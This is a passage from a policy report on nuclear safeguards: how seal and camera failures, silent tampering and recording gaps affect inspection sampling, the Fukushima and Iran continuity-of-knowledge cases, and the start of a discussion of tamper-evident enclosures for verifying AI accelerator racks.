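The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rough estimate is better than none. For the store of 500 containers, Richter's caution seems justified, because a small error in P_CS can change the sample from 80 containers to zero. For casks, a rough estimate is better than none. It can't be used to cut measurements, because inspectors won't open the casks whatever the estimate is, but it can help the IAEA decide which equipment to improve.

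Suppose a cask has a seal that would reveal 80% of thefts and a camera that would reveal 70%. If the two are independent, together they miss 6% of thefts, and a better seal that reveals 90% would halve that to 3%. Now add a 5% chance that an insider can defeat both. The two measures then miss 10.7% of thefts with the old seal and 7.9% with the new one, so the better seal removes only about a quarter of the misses. The agency might do better to spend the money on making it harder for one person to defeat both measures. These inputs are invented, but the comparison would hold for a wide range of them, and it can't be made under a rule that considers only whether there are two measures.

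## What a failed seal or a recording gap does to detection probability

Suppose inspectors at the store of 500 containers re-measure a residual sample of 28 at each visit and want a 90% chance of detecting the theft of four containers, which together hold one significant quantity (SQ). The seals and cameras must then have at least an 87.5% chance of revealing the theft (P_CS ≥ 0.875).

Seals and cameras can fail visibly or silently. In a visible failure, such as a broken seal or a missing recording, inspectors know they have lost evidence and can measure more containers to make up for it. In a silent failure, someone has gained access but the seal or recording shows no sign of it, so inspectors make their usual 28 measurements and may reach the wrong conclusion.

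### Broken seals

Suppose inspectors arrive and find 50 of the 500 seals broken. The state should already have told them, because the IAEA normally expects notice "by the fastest means available" when something compromises a seal or camera. Whatever the explanation, inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge for those 50 containers, but not for the other 450.

They can therefore treat the 50 as a separate stratum and sample it at the high level, as if those containers had never been sealed. The sample-size formula gives 50 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 22 measurements. The 450 containers with intact seals stay at the low level and need 25, for a total of 47.

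| Broken seals | Measurements in the broken group (high level) | Measurements in the intact group (low level) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| 50 | 22 | 25 | 47 |
| 100 | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| 250 | 110 | 14 | 124 |
| 500 | 219 | 0 | 219 |

Every ten broken seals add about four measurements, so a store with a modest number of failures keeps most of the reduction in sample size. But inspectors have to sample the containers with broken seals separately from the rest. If they spread the same 47 measurements at random over all 500 containers, their chance of detecting a theft of four containers from the broken-seal group would fall from 91% to 33%.

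Taking some containers from each group doesn't help a diverter here if the seals are as good as the inspectors assume. This differs from the enrichment plant that Bevill and colleagues modeled, where splitting the theft between strata made it harder to detect. An emptied container in the broken group has a 56% chance of escaping measurement. One in the intact group has a 95% chance, but the diverter must also open its seal unnoticed. If openings are independent, a P_CS of 0.875 for four containers means that each opening has a 59% chance of going unnoticed. Multiplying 95% by 59% gives 56%, so both groups are equally risky for the diverter.

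Breaking extra seals as decoys doesn't help a thief much either. If the thief cut only the seals on the four containers they stole from, inspectors would measure those four and discover the theft. If the thief broke another 46, a sample of 22 would still have a 91% chance of finding it. Even if the thief broke all 500, the chance of detection would be 90%, and nobody could overlook that many broken seals.

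Inspectors could also measure all 50 containers, for a total of 75 measurements. That seems worthwhile if the state can't explain the broken seal, because the formula's 90% target is meant for planning routine inspections.

### Gaps in the recordings

If a camera is the only containment and surveillance (C/S) measure on the hall and it stops for a weekend, inspectors go back to 219 measurements. If intact seals also cover the hall and the rules accept seals alone, the sample can stay at 28 despite the same camera failure.

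A sample of 28 containers may be too small if a seal or camera fails. Suppose the seals and the camera would each independently reveal 65% of thefts. Together they would reveal almost 88%, just enough to justify a sample of 28. If the camera fails, the seals and 28 measurements together give only a 72% chance of detecting a theft. Inspectors would need to measure 135 containers to get back to 90%.

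Inspectors can safely ignore a recording gap only if it is shorter than the fastest removal they think possible. If the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, losing two in a row leaves 30 minutes unobserved, just long enough for the removal assumed earlier.

One crew would need two hours to remove four containers one after another, but four crews, or one forklift that could carry all four, might finish in 30 minutes. A gap shorter than two hours may therefore be long enough for a diversion. A diverter could also use several short gaps. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, in which small thefts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, as opposed to abrupt diversion in a single action. Inspectors could miss this pattern if they dismiss each short gap separately, so they should also consider the gaps together.

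The residual sample is better at detecting a slow theft than a sudden one. If a diverter emptied one container before each of four monthly visits, inspectors could measure the first container at any of the four visits, the second at any of three, and so on. With samples of 28 at each visit, they would have a 44% chance of finding at least one emptied container by the end of the fourth. If the diverter instead emptied all four just before a single visit, inspectors would have a 21% chance of finding one at that visit.

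Average reliability is a poor guide to the risk from gaps. Even with the 99.9% availability that the IAEA reports, a camera could be out of service for almost nine hours a year. A theft at a random time would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting during those hours. But a diverter who caused the gap, or heard about it from a colleague, would have time for 17 half-hour removals.

### When nobody notices the failure

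Suppose a diverter has found four containers whose seals won't reveal access, perhaps because an inspector fitted them badly or because the diverter has a technique that works on one batch of seals. If no camera reveals the access either, only the residual sample can detect the diversion, and the chance of detection at the next visit falls from 90% to about 21%. Without a residual sample, the chance is zero however many times inspectors return to check the seals.

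Knowing how often an opened seal passes inspection, say one time in ten, isn't enough to predict the effect on detection probability.

| How the failures occur | Chance that all four opened seals pass | Detection with seals alone | Detection with seals and 28 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, and unknown to the diverter | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| All together, from one cause | 10% | 90% | 92% |
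| Known to the diverter beforehand | 100% | 0% | 21% |

If a diverter opens four seals, each with a 0.1 chance of failing to reveal it, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the failures have one common cause, such as an opening technique that examiners don't recognize, that chance rises to 1 in 10. A diverter who already knows which seals will pass examination after being opened can open only those and be certain that the seals won't reveal it.

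Even a rare common cause can make it much more likely that all the seals fail together. Suppose each seal has a 10% chance of failing, which includes a 1% chance that a single cause makes all the seals fail, and the other failures are independent. The chance that all four opened seals pass is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than if all failures were independent.

Better seals may not help against a diverter who knows which ones are bad. With a 10% failure rate, about 50 of the store's seals would pass inspection after being opened. Cutting the rate to 1% would still leave about five, and the diverter needs only four. Preventing the diverter from learning which seals are bad would be more useful, as would replacing seals at random before anyone can use that knowledge.

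### When a second device adds little

Dual C/S is meant to protect against such failures. Suppose a seal system and a camera system would each miss 10% of thefts. If they fail independently, only 1% of thefts would get past both. The benefit is smaller if one event can defeat both systems.

| Chance that one event defeats both systems | Thefts that both miss | Reduction in misses from adding the second system |
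|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 82% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | None |

In the last row, the two systems always fail together. Two electronic seals of the same model on the same lid could come close to this, because someone who had learned to defeat one could probably defeat the other. A metal seal and a camera are less likely to fail together, since they don't share a power supply, software or weak points.

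Industrial safety engineers face the same problem with protective systems, though usually without an adversary. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends preventing common-cause failures by using diverse technology, independent utilities, independent maintenance and testing, and physical separation. In the store, that would mean using different kinds of devices with separate power supplies and separate technicians. Separate technicians may be the hardest to arrange, because sending two people to a remote site costs more than sending one, but a single technician who services both the seals and the cameras could be able to defeat both.

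A second device can also add little if the diverter chooses a method that it rarely detects. The camera might detect 90% of attempts to carry a whole drum out of the hall but only 20% of attempts to open a drum quickly where it stands. If the seals miss 10% of thefts either way, a diverter who opens drums in place escapes both systems 8% of the time, compared with 1% for one who carries them out. A camera that performs well in tests where forklifts remove whole drums might therefore add very little against a diverter who opens them in place.

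Adding a device also creates another opportunity for visible failure. Suppose each device covers the whole hall and has a 5% chance of failing visibly between visits. With one device, a failure would raise the number of measurements inspectors must take from 28 to 219, adding an average of about 10 per visit. With two devices, the average would rise to about 19 extra measurements if the rules require both to work, but fall below one if they accept either.

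### The case for a residual sample

If the seals could fail only through a common cause, and that had a 10% chance of happening, the residual sample would hardly seem worthwhile. Its 28 measurements per visit would raise the detection probability only from 90% to 92%.

Even when P_CS is zero, a diverter with perfect knowledge of the seals faces a 21% chance of detection at the next visit, because they can't predict which containers inspectors will measure.

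That chance accumulates, because an empty container stays empty unless the diverter refills it. With a fresh sample of 28 each month, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the theft within three visits and a 90% chance within ten. A government that needed only a few weeks to build a weapon might accept that risk, but one that wanted to keep the theft secret for years probably shouldn't.

The 21% figure also assumes that inspectors recognize every defective container they measure. ESARDA (2022), the European association for safeguards research, gives an example in which they don't. Two of ten items are defective, and measurement always reveals the defect in one but reveals it in the other only half the time. One random measurement therefore has a 20% chance of selecting a defective item but only a 15% chance of detecting one. If measurements in the store revealed an emptied container only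 80% of the time, perhaps because the diverter had put in a dummy, the residual sample's 21% chance of detection would fall to about 17%.

Skimming is a greater danger, because a diverter who can open seals without leaving a trace could take a tenth of the contents from each of 40 containers. A residual sample of 28 would have about a 1% chance of detecting this with the quick instrument described earlier, and about a 91% chance with the precise instrument.

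The residual sample should therefore be small and precise. Inspectors who don't have time for 219 precise measurements might have time for 28. Against that sample, the diverter's best option would be to empty four containers, which brings the chance of detection back to 21%. Inspectors who want more protection against silent failures need a larger sample.

### False alarms and what they cost

Checking many seals will produce false alarms even if each check is very accurate. Suppose examiners wrongly suspect one intact seal in a thousand. If they checked all 500 seals on a visit, they would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. With monthly visits, they could expect false alarms on four or five visits a year.

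If thefts are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a theft before a given visit is 1 in 1,000. After a visit with at least one alarm, the chance that a theft has occurred is only about 0.2%. Inspectors who had followed up many false alarms might stop taking them seriously, and a patient diverter could encourage this by arranging minor accidents for a year before stealing anything. A fixed rule for following up every broken seal protects against this, because inspectors don't have to judge each time whether the explanation sounds plausible.

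Inspectors who doubt a seal need to make one extra measurement, but if they doubt a recording of the whole hall, they could need to make 191. They can therefore be much more suspicious of individual seals than of hall-wide recordings.

Suppose stricter seal examinations raised P_CS from 0.8 to 0.9 but also raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. Under the looser standard, inspectors would measure a residual sample of 80 and about five containers with wrongly suspected seals, 85 in total. Under the stricter standard, they would measure about 25 such containers and need no residual sample to reach 90%. Even if they kept the sample of 28 to protect against silent failures, they would make only 53 measurements.

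Measurements cause false alarms too. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, an untouched container has about a 0.14% chance of failing. With 219 measurements, inspectors have a 26% chance of at least one such failure, compared with 4% for 28. They can measure the suspect container again with a better instrument, and the IAEA has follow-up sampling plans that specify additional measurements when the original sample contains a defect. A larger sample therefore means more follow-up work as well as more planned measurements.

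### Why inspectors plan for the worst case

An average is a reasonable guide in most kinds of quality control because nobody decides where the faults appear, but a diverter chooses where to act. Abbas and Peerani include a chapter that treats the inspection as a game in which the operator picks the theft that is hardest to detect and the inspectors pick the plan that makes detection most likely. The solution is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own.

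Inspectors can plan this way without believing that the operator is dishonest. They are calculating the chance of detecting a theft if one has happened, and anyone who stole plutonium would presumably try to avoid being caught.

However, if inspectors took worst-case planning so far as to assume that the diverter could always open any seal without leaving a trace, P_CS would be zero and they would measure 219 containers at every visit. They therefore have to decide which advantages a diverter can plausibly have. They can fairly assume that the diverter knows the camera schedule, the layout of the hall and the verification level, but assuming that the diverter can also defeat every type of seal would mean giving up on C/S.

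As a practical compromise, inspectors could require a 90% detection probability on their best estimate of P_CS and a lower minimum if the seals and cameras have failed completely. With 28 measurements, they meet the first target as long as the chance of a complete silent failure is no more than 12.5%, and detection probability is still 21% if that failure occurs. With no residual sample, they can tolerate a 10% chance of complete failure, and detection probability falls to zero if it occurs. The two plans differ little on the first target, so inspectors need the second to see how much protection the sample provides.

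A 21% minimum isn't high, and the right minimum can't be derived mathematically. Choosing one means deciding how much work to put into guarding against a failure that may never happen.

### Measuring again may come too late

After a visible failure, inspectors can measure 219 containers and again have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of one SQ from the present stock, without relying on an unbroken record. They can then reseal the containers, and continuity of knowledge starts from the new measurement.

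Remeasuring the stock after a gap doesn't show what happened during the gap. Someone could have taken a container away and returned it before the inspectors came. They could also have filled empty containers for the inspection with material borrowed from another facility. To counter borrowing, the IAEA can inspect two or more facilities at the same time or close together, so that the same plutonium can't be counted twice. A gap at one facility can therefore require measurements at another.

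The IAEA's inspection goal has separate components for quantity and timeliness. For quantity, inspectors need to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material during the accounting period. A thorough measurement at the end can support this conclusion even if a camera failed partway through. For timeliness, they need periodic checks that would reveal an abrupt loss soon after it happened, and a later measurement can't make up for a missed monthly check.

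Suppose the store's only camera fails the day after a visit and inspectors discover this a month later. If they can measure 20 containers a day (an invented rate), the 219 measurements take 11 working days, so they finish about 45 days after the failure. They have missed the one-month goal, and a state that started with a pure plutonium compound would need only one to three weeks to make metal parts for a weapon. If the parts already exist, finding the empty containers still exposes the theft, but too late for other governments to prevent the parts from being made.

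With remote reports on the camera's condition, a team could finish the 219 measurements about 27 days after the failure, just within the month, if the review took three working days and the team arrived within another week. If the team measured the containers in random order, it would have a 50% chance of finding a theft after the first 80, or four days' work, though a state that moved quickly might still finish before the team did.

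Some gaps last much longer because inspectors can't reach the site, as happened at Fukushima and in Iran.

A silent failure can delay detection the most, because inspectors don't know they need to measure anything. Suppose they learn that someone has been able to open a common type of seal for five years. Every check of that type during those years is in doubt, and all the stores that used it lose continuity of knowledge on the same day. If 50 stores like this one depended on the seal, inspectors would need 10,950 measurements to restore a 90% chance of detection in each. At 20 containers a day, one team would need more than two years, and most of the stores would wait for much of that time.

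## What it took to restore knowledge at Fukushima and in Iran

If the only camera in the store of 500 containers failed, inspectors could measure 219 containers in 11 working days and start again. This requires access to the store and a complete list of what should be there. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in 2011, inspectors had such a list but couldn't go in. In Iran, they have been kept out of the bombed nuclear plants since June 2025, and they have no reliable list of the country's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

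### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Fukushima Dai-ichi, and three of its six reactors partly melted. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA restored its knowledge of the site. It is the participants' own account, written by staff of the IAEA, Japan's nuclear regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

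The reactors and two storage buildings held 14,633 fuel assemblies. Of these, 2,808 were in reactor cores, 11,329 were spent fuel in ponds and dry casks, and 496 were fresh. Before the accident, inspectors checked each facility's full inventory once a year and made random visits in between.

At Fukushima, the IAEA's cameras lost power, and nobody could reach the seals on the reactor cores. Radiation and damage to the site also kept inspectors from re-measuring the fuel. The same accident therefore disabled containment and surveillance (C/S) and prevented re-measurement, although the formula for combining the two treats them as independent.

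#### The anomaly procedure

The IAEA opened an "anomaly" for every facility on the site. This is its formal term for an unusual condition that limits its ability to conclude that nobody has diverted material from a facility. Opening an anomaly doesn't accuse anyone of theft. Staff follow a set procedure to handle, report and eventually resolve it, which they can do by verifying the material again.

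It then drew up a plan that covered the ways someone might divert the fuel. Inspectors made extra visits elsewhere in Japan, and analysts studied satellite images and public information about Fukushima. A thief would have had to take the fuel somewhere, so checks at other sites could help detect a theft, though none of this could replace a measurement.

Inspectors first returned in October 2011, seven months after the accident and well past the three-month detection goal for spent fuel. They went to the least damaged buildings, where they checked and replaced the seals they could reach and installed new cameras, though these couldn't show what had happened since March. They couldn't verify the fuel in the ponds or reach the fuel in the cores of Units 5 and 6, so they put this fuel under surveillance to measure later.

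#### Three categories of fuel

The IAEA divided the fuel by how hard it was to reach. The numbers in this table are sums of the inventories that Murray and colleagues give for each building.

| Fuel | Assemblies in March 2011 | The IAEA's approach | Re-verified by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In accessible buildings (Units 5 and 6, the shared pond and the cask store) | 10,029 (69%) | Keep it under C/S and measure it when conditions allow | All |
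| In the ponds of damaged Units 1 to 4 | 3,108 (21%) | Watch for removals and measure it as TEPCO brings it out | 2,101 |
| In the damaged cores of Units 1 to 3 | 1,496 (10%) | Check that it stays there and safeguard it as TEPCO retrieves it | None |

Inspectors took four years to re-verify the first category because they had to wait for working cranes and fuel-handling machines. At the three seconds per assembly that Krieger and colleagues allow for the simplest viewing device, one inspector could check all 6,375 assemblies in the shared pond in under six hours. A calculation based only on the number of measurements would have badly underestimated the delay.

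For the second category, TEPCO first had to build new covers with lifting equipment over the damaged reactors. It moved the fuel from Unit 4 to the shared pond between November 2013 and the end of 2014, and the fuel from Unit 3 between April 2019 and February 2021. Cameras recorded the casks leaving Unit 4 and arriving at the shared pond, where inspectors verified the assemblies. TEPCO and the inspectors then repeated the process for Unit 3. By 2021, inspectors had re-verified 12,130 assemblies, 83% of the site's total.

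Inspectors normally identify spent fuel in a pond by its faint glow, but rubble and deposits hid the glow of some assemblies from Unit 3. Inspectors checked the whole group with a more sensitive viewer, put the obscured assemblies in a separate stratum and tested those with a radiation detector. Deposits also covered the serial numbers of some fresh assemblies. Inspectors adapted another detector to confirm that these contained uranium-235, but couldn't use it to identify individual assemblies.

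Inspectors checked the obscured spent fuel with a detector that picks up fission products, the radioactive remains of used fuel. It can expose a dummy assembly, but it is a weak test for a few missing pins. Re-verification therefore didn't rule out every possible theft from every assembly, although inspectors used a more discriminating instrument on fuel going into dry casks.

#### Watching fuel that nobody could measure

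While the fuel remained in the damaged buildings, the IAEA gathered substitute evidence. It installed cameras and a purpose-built radiation monitor on a hillside facing Units 1 to 3. The monitor can detect someone lifting an unshielded assembly out of a pond. A shielded cask would hide much of the radiation, but it would also be large and heavy, so the cameras would be more likely to catch it. As TEPCO built new routes into the reactors, the agency added cameras there too.

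Inspectors also wanted to visit important places on the site regularly and at short notice. Japan's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, already allowed short-notice visits but did not let the agency make them systematically. Japan therefore invited the IAEA to make routine visits under a different article. TEPCO shared its plans, radiation surveys and video from robots inside the reactors. From 2012, a joint task force met to work on the problems.

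The wreckage and radiation that kept inspectors out would also have made stealing the fuel difficult and dangerous. A seven-month gap at Fukushima was therefore less worrying than the same gap would be at the store of 500 containers, where a forklift could remove a drum in half an hour.

The sample-size formula applies only to separate items with a declared content, so it can't be used for the melted fuel, which is no longer made up of separate items. In 2021, the IAEA was still studying how to account for this fuel.

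Under TEPCO's 2021 schedule, workers would start removing fuel from Unit 2's pond between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, and from Unit 1's in 2027 or 2028. Even on that schedule, inspectors would still be waiting in 2026, 15 years after the accident, to verify the 392 assemblies in Unit 1's pond and nearly all the melted fuel, which together make up about 13% of the original inventory. Unit 3's pond is empty, but the anomaly there stays open until TEPCO has recovered the fuel from the core and inspectors have verified it.

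### Iran's centrifuge workshops

Inspectors lost one kind of monitoring in Iran before the bombing and another because of it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. Inspectors used seals and cameras to monitor the equipment that made rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts, so they could compare the number of parts Iran declared with the workshops' activity.

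The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began dropping its commitments the following year. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021. Many of the agency's cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran and inspectors couldn't review them.

The record was soon incomplete. In June 2021, an attack hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran later admitted removing several of the IAEA's cameras there (Karimi and Debre, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*), and the agency found cameras destroyed and damaged. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a Washington think tank, dated the resulting gap from June 2021 to January 2022. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, telling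 the agency's board that confidence in continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time".

In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras and of devices that measured enrichment at its Natanz plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The order did not cover the roughly 40 other cameras that fell under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran therefore ended the monitoring of its centrifuge production, but inspectors could still verify its declared uranium.

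The agency became steadily more pessimistic about recovering the centrifuge record:

- In June 2022, the IAEA (2022) said that the removals had ended the possibility of full confidence that Iran would declare every centrifuge it had made since February 2021.
- That September, the IAEA (2022) said that "considerable challenges would remain" even if Iran handed over all its records and the recordings proved complete and accurate.
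- In November, the IAEA (2022) warned that a new baseline would take considerable time to establish, and that its uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted.
- By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it would not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge.

The recordings that might have helped stop in June 2022 and may no longer exist. In 2022, inspectors stored cameras and their data under seal at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Isfahan. In June 2025, strikes hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. Remote transmission to Vienna would have protected the recordings, but Iran did not allow it.

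### Iran's uranium

Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's operating enrichment plants and measure its uranium. They were at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June, the United States joined, and the strikes continued until 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day of the attacks and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

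The IAEA had a good baseline for the most sensitive material. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. If all of it was at 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities (SQs). The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg partly from how the plants had operated in the past.

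However, the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. On the day the strikes began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. In its report that September, the agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the current inventories and that this "urgently needs to be addressed". It did not describe this loss as permanent, although it did describe the loss for centrifuges that way.

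#### Partial access, then almost none

In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every facility that the 2025 strikes had not hit, except one that was in early construction and held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

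The agency relied on satellite images for those. In February 2026, it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images can show that a truck visited the tunnel, but not what it carried. In March, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the uranium was still there.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June, but nowhere else. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuge inventory among the things the agency could not verify. The agency also knew less about sites that the 2025 strikes had missed. In February, it could still confirm that two Tehran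 facilities had not been reprocessing fuel as of late December, but by June it could no longer say whether they were.

Inspectors had no access to any facility in Iran in the reporting period before September 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. They went back to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. In its next report, in November, the agency said inspectors had never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the 2025 strikes. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

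The two sides disagree about why the gap continues. The four Western governments, citing Grossi, said that "no current technical reason" kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under threat of further attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). According to Iranian state media, Iran's ambassador argues that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

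Iran has reason to fear further attack, since the second war began less than two weeks after inspectors visited two of its sites. But Iran has kept inspectors away from most of the sites that the 2025 strikes missed, so bomb damage can't be the main obstacle there. By November 2026, the gap in knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium had lasted 17 months, compared with a detection goal of one month.

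### Measuring a stock and reconstructing a history

The June 2025 figures give inspectors a starting point for Iran's declared uranium. If Iran says where the uranium is and lets them in, they can weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the results with those figures. They can establish how much is there now without knowing everything that has happened to it since. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* quotes the IAEA as seeking the "re-establishment of the current status" of the inventories, which is a more modest aim than recovering their history.

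Inspectors would first need a new declaration from Iran, and the agency has repeatedly asked for one covering the bombed facilities and their material. Even then, the result might be ambiguous. One SQ corresponds to about 42 kg of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If that much were missing, Iran could say the bombing had destroyed or buried it, and remeasuring the rest wouldn't show whether that was true.

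Centrifuges are harder because inspectors don't know how many there should be. Before the strikes, they could count the machines installed in Iran's declared plants, more than 20,000 in 125 groups called cascades, but not any that Iran had made and put elsewhere. If the workshops had made five more centrifuges a month than Iran declared (a hypothetical rate), they would have made 260 undeclared machines in the 52 months between February 2021 and June 2025, more than enough for an average cascade of about 160.

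Sampling can't detect undeclared centrifuges, because inspectors draw the sample from a list of declared items. Inspectors could examine every centrifuge Iran showed them, find no discrepancy and still have no chance of detecting the extra 260.

Inspectors could try to work out past production from purchase records, workshop logs and the surviving recordings. But Iran would supply most of the records, and the cameras were meant to provide evidence that didn't depend on Iran's word. A search might also find hidden machines, but finding none would be weaker evidence than an unbroken record of production.

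Some materials present the same problem as machines. The IAEA says that it can't restore continuity of knowledge for heavy water, which some reactors use, or for uranium ore concentrate, which mills produce from mined uranium ore. Inspectors could weigh any drum of ore concentrate that Iran gave them, but that wouldn't show how many others Iran had filled since February 2021. A present measurement is enough only if inspectors already know how much there should be, which they don't when the total depends on production that nobody watched.

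The lost production records also make a future uranium count less reassuring. A state with undeclared ore concentrate could enrich that uranium if it also had hidden centrifuges and a way to convert the concentrate into gas. It might even use the enriched uranium to replace declared material it had taken. Nothing the IAEA has reported shows that Iran has done so. But even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they would still have to look for undeclared enrichment.

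For centrifuges, the agency can at best set a new baseline. Inspectors would count the centrifuges Iran declares, look for signs of undeclared ones and monitor production from then on. The record of future production could again be unbroken, but the starting total would remain uncertain.

### How the cases differ

| | Fukushima | Iran's declared uranium | Iran's centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the gap | Earthquake and tsunami | Military strikes, then lack of access | Iran's decision to end the extra monitoring |
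| Cooperation | Close | Limited, with no report on the bombed sites | No access to the workshops since February 2021 |
| First return | Seven months, to the least damaged buildings | None to the bombed sites by November 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| What inspectors had tracked | A stock | A stock | A history of production |
| What new measurements can restore | Present inventory, as TEPCO recovers the fuel | Present inventory, if Iran declares it and allows access | A new baseline, but not the missing history |

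Inspectors had re-verified 83% of Fukushima's fuel within ten years, even though the plant suffered worse physical damage than many of the Iranian sites they can't enter. Cooperation explains much of the difference. But even full cooperation from Iran's government would not be enough to restore knowledge of its centrifuges, because the recordings inspectors would need were never made.

These cases don't help estimate how often seals and cameras fail in an ordinary year. Continuity broke down because of a disaster, a political decision and two wars, and the cases are well known because the breakdowns were large. Estimating a failure rate would also require counting the sites where continuity held and the smaller losses that drew no attention.

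The two cases provide even less evidence about silent failures, because everyone knew that inspectors had lost access. Fukushima also did not test whether inspectors would detect theft. Murray and colleagues report no missing assemblies among the 12,130 that inspectors re-verified, but there is no sign that anyone tried to steal one.

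## How tamper-evident enclosures could preserve an inspection of AI server racks

The chips in a data center are also a stock, so inspectors who lose track of them can count them again. The computations those chips have run are a history, and a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. Seals and cameras can preserve what inspectors know about the chips but reveal very little about the computations.

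Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips designed to do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Several accelerators share a tray, also called a server, and a rack is a cabinet full of trays. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 accelerators, so a data center with 2,000 such racks would have 144,000.

Several kinds of agreement would require someone to check this hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two violations: a data center larger than the agreement allows, and an unauthorized training run, such as one that uses more computation than a set limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) also discusses agreements to share chips, where the sender wants evidence that the recipient isn't misusing them. It judges that states could not verify rules on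 data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Seals would help most with a limit on the number of chips, because that is closest to a nuclear inventory.

### What the first inspection would have to establish

Inspectors would first need to know how many accelerators each rack holds and which ones they are. A serial number on a label is easy to copy. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, contain a private key, so an inspector can send the chip a random number and check the signature on its reply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that current chips protect this key well enough against a government. Anyone who extracted the key could pass off another chip as the original.

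Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could check such identities. The operator would report the identifier of every advanced AI chip, and inspectors would pick some at random and ask to see them. Sampling would expose missing chips but not undeclared ones, just as inspectors can't find undeclared centrifuges by sampling declared ones. Inspectors would therefore also count the chips in the server rooms, search rooms that supposedly have none, and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. They would watch the exits during the search so that nobody could move chips out.

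The agreement might also require certain features in the accelerators, such as a log of their activity, but these are much harder to check. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Cutting up a few chips would not verify the rest, because nobody can prove that they are identical. A hidden flaw that is present when inspectors seal the rack will still be there ten years later, and the intact seal will show only that nobody has replaced the accelerator. Several proposals therefore put the trusted parts outside the accelerator, in simpler devices that both sides can examine.

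Inspectors would then trace every cable leaving the rack to learn where it goes. They would also need to confirm that the rack has no other way to communicate, which is difficult because a radio transmitter can be very small.

Finally, inspectors would check that any monitoring devices are the approved ones and are fitted correctly, since a device on the wrong cable could accurately record irrelevant traffic. They should then close and seal the rack before leaving it, for the same reason that nuclear inspectors seal a drum of plutonium as soon as they have measured it.

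### Building an enclosure around a rack

A tamper-evident enclosure could surround a single chip, a whole room or anything in between. Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare the options in *Part II* of a study of hardware-based guarantees for AI. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But the more accelerators an enclosure contains, the more often one of them will need repair, and the more an intruder gains by defeating it once.

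| Boundary | Enclosures needed for 144,000 accelerators | Accelerators exposed by one opening | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 144,000 | 1 | Letting the heat out through a very thin barrier |
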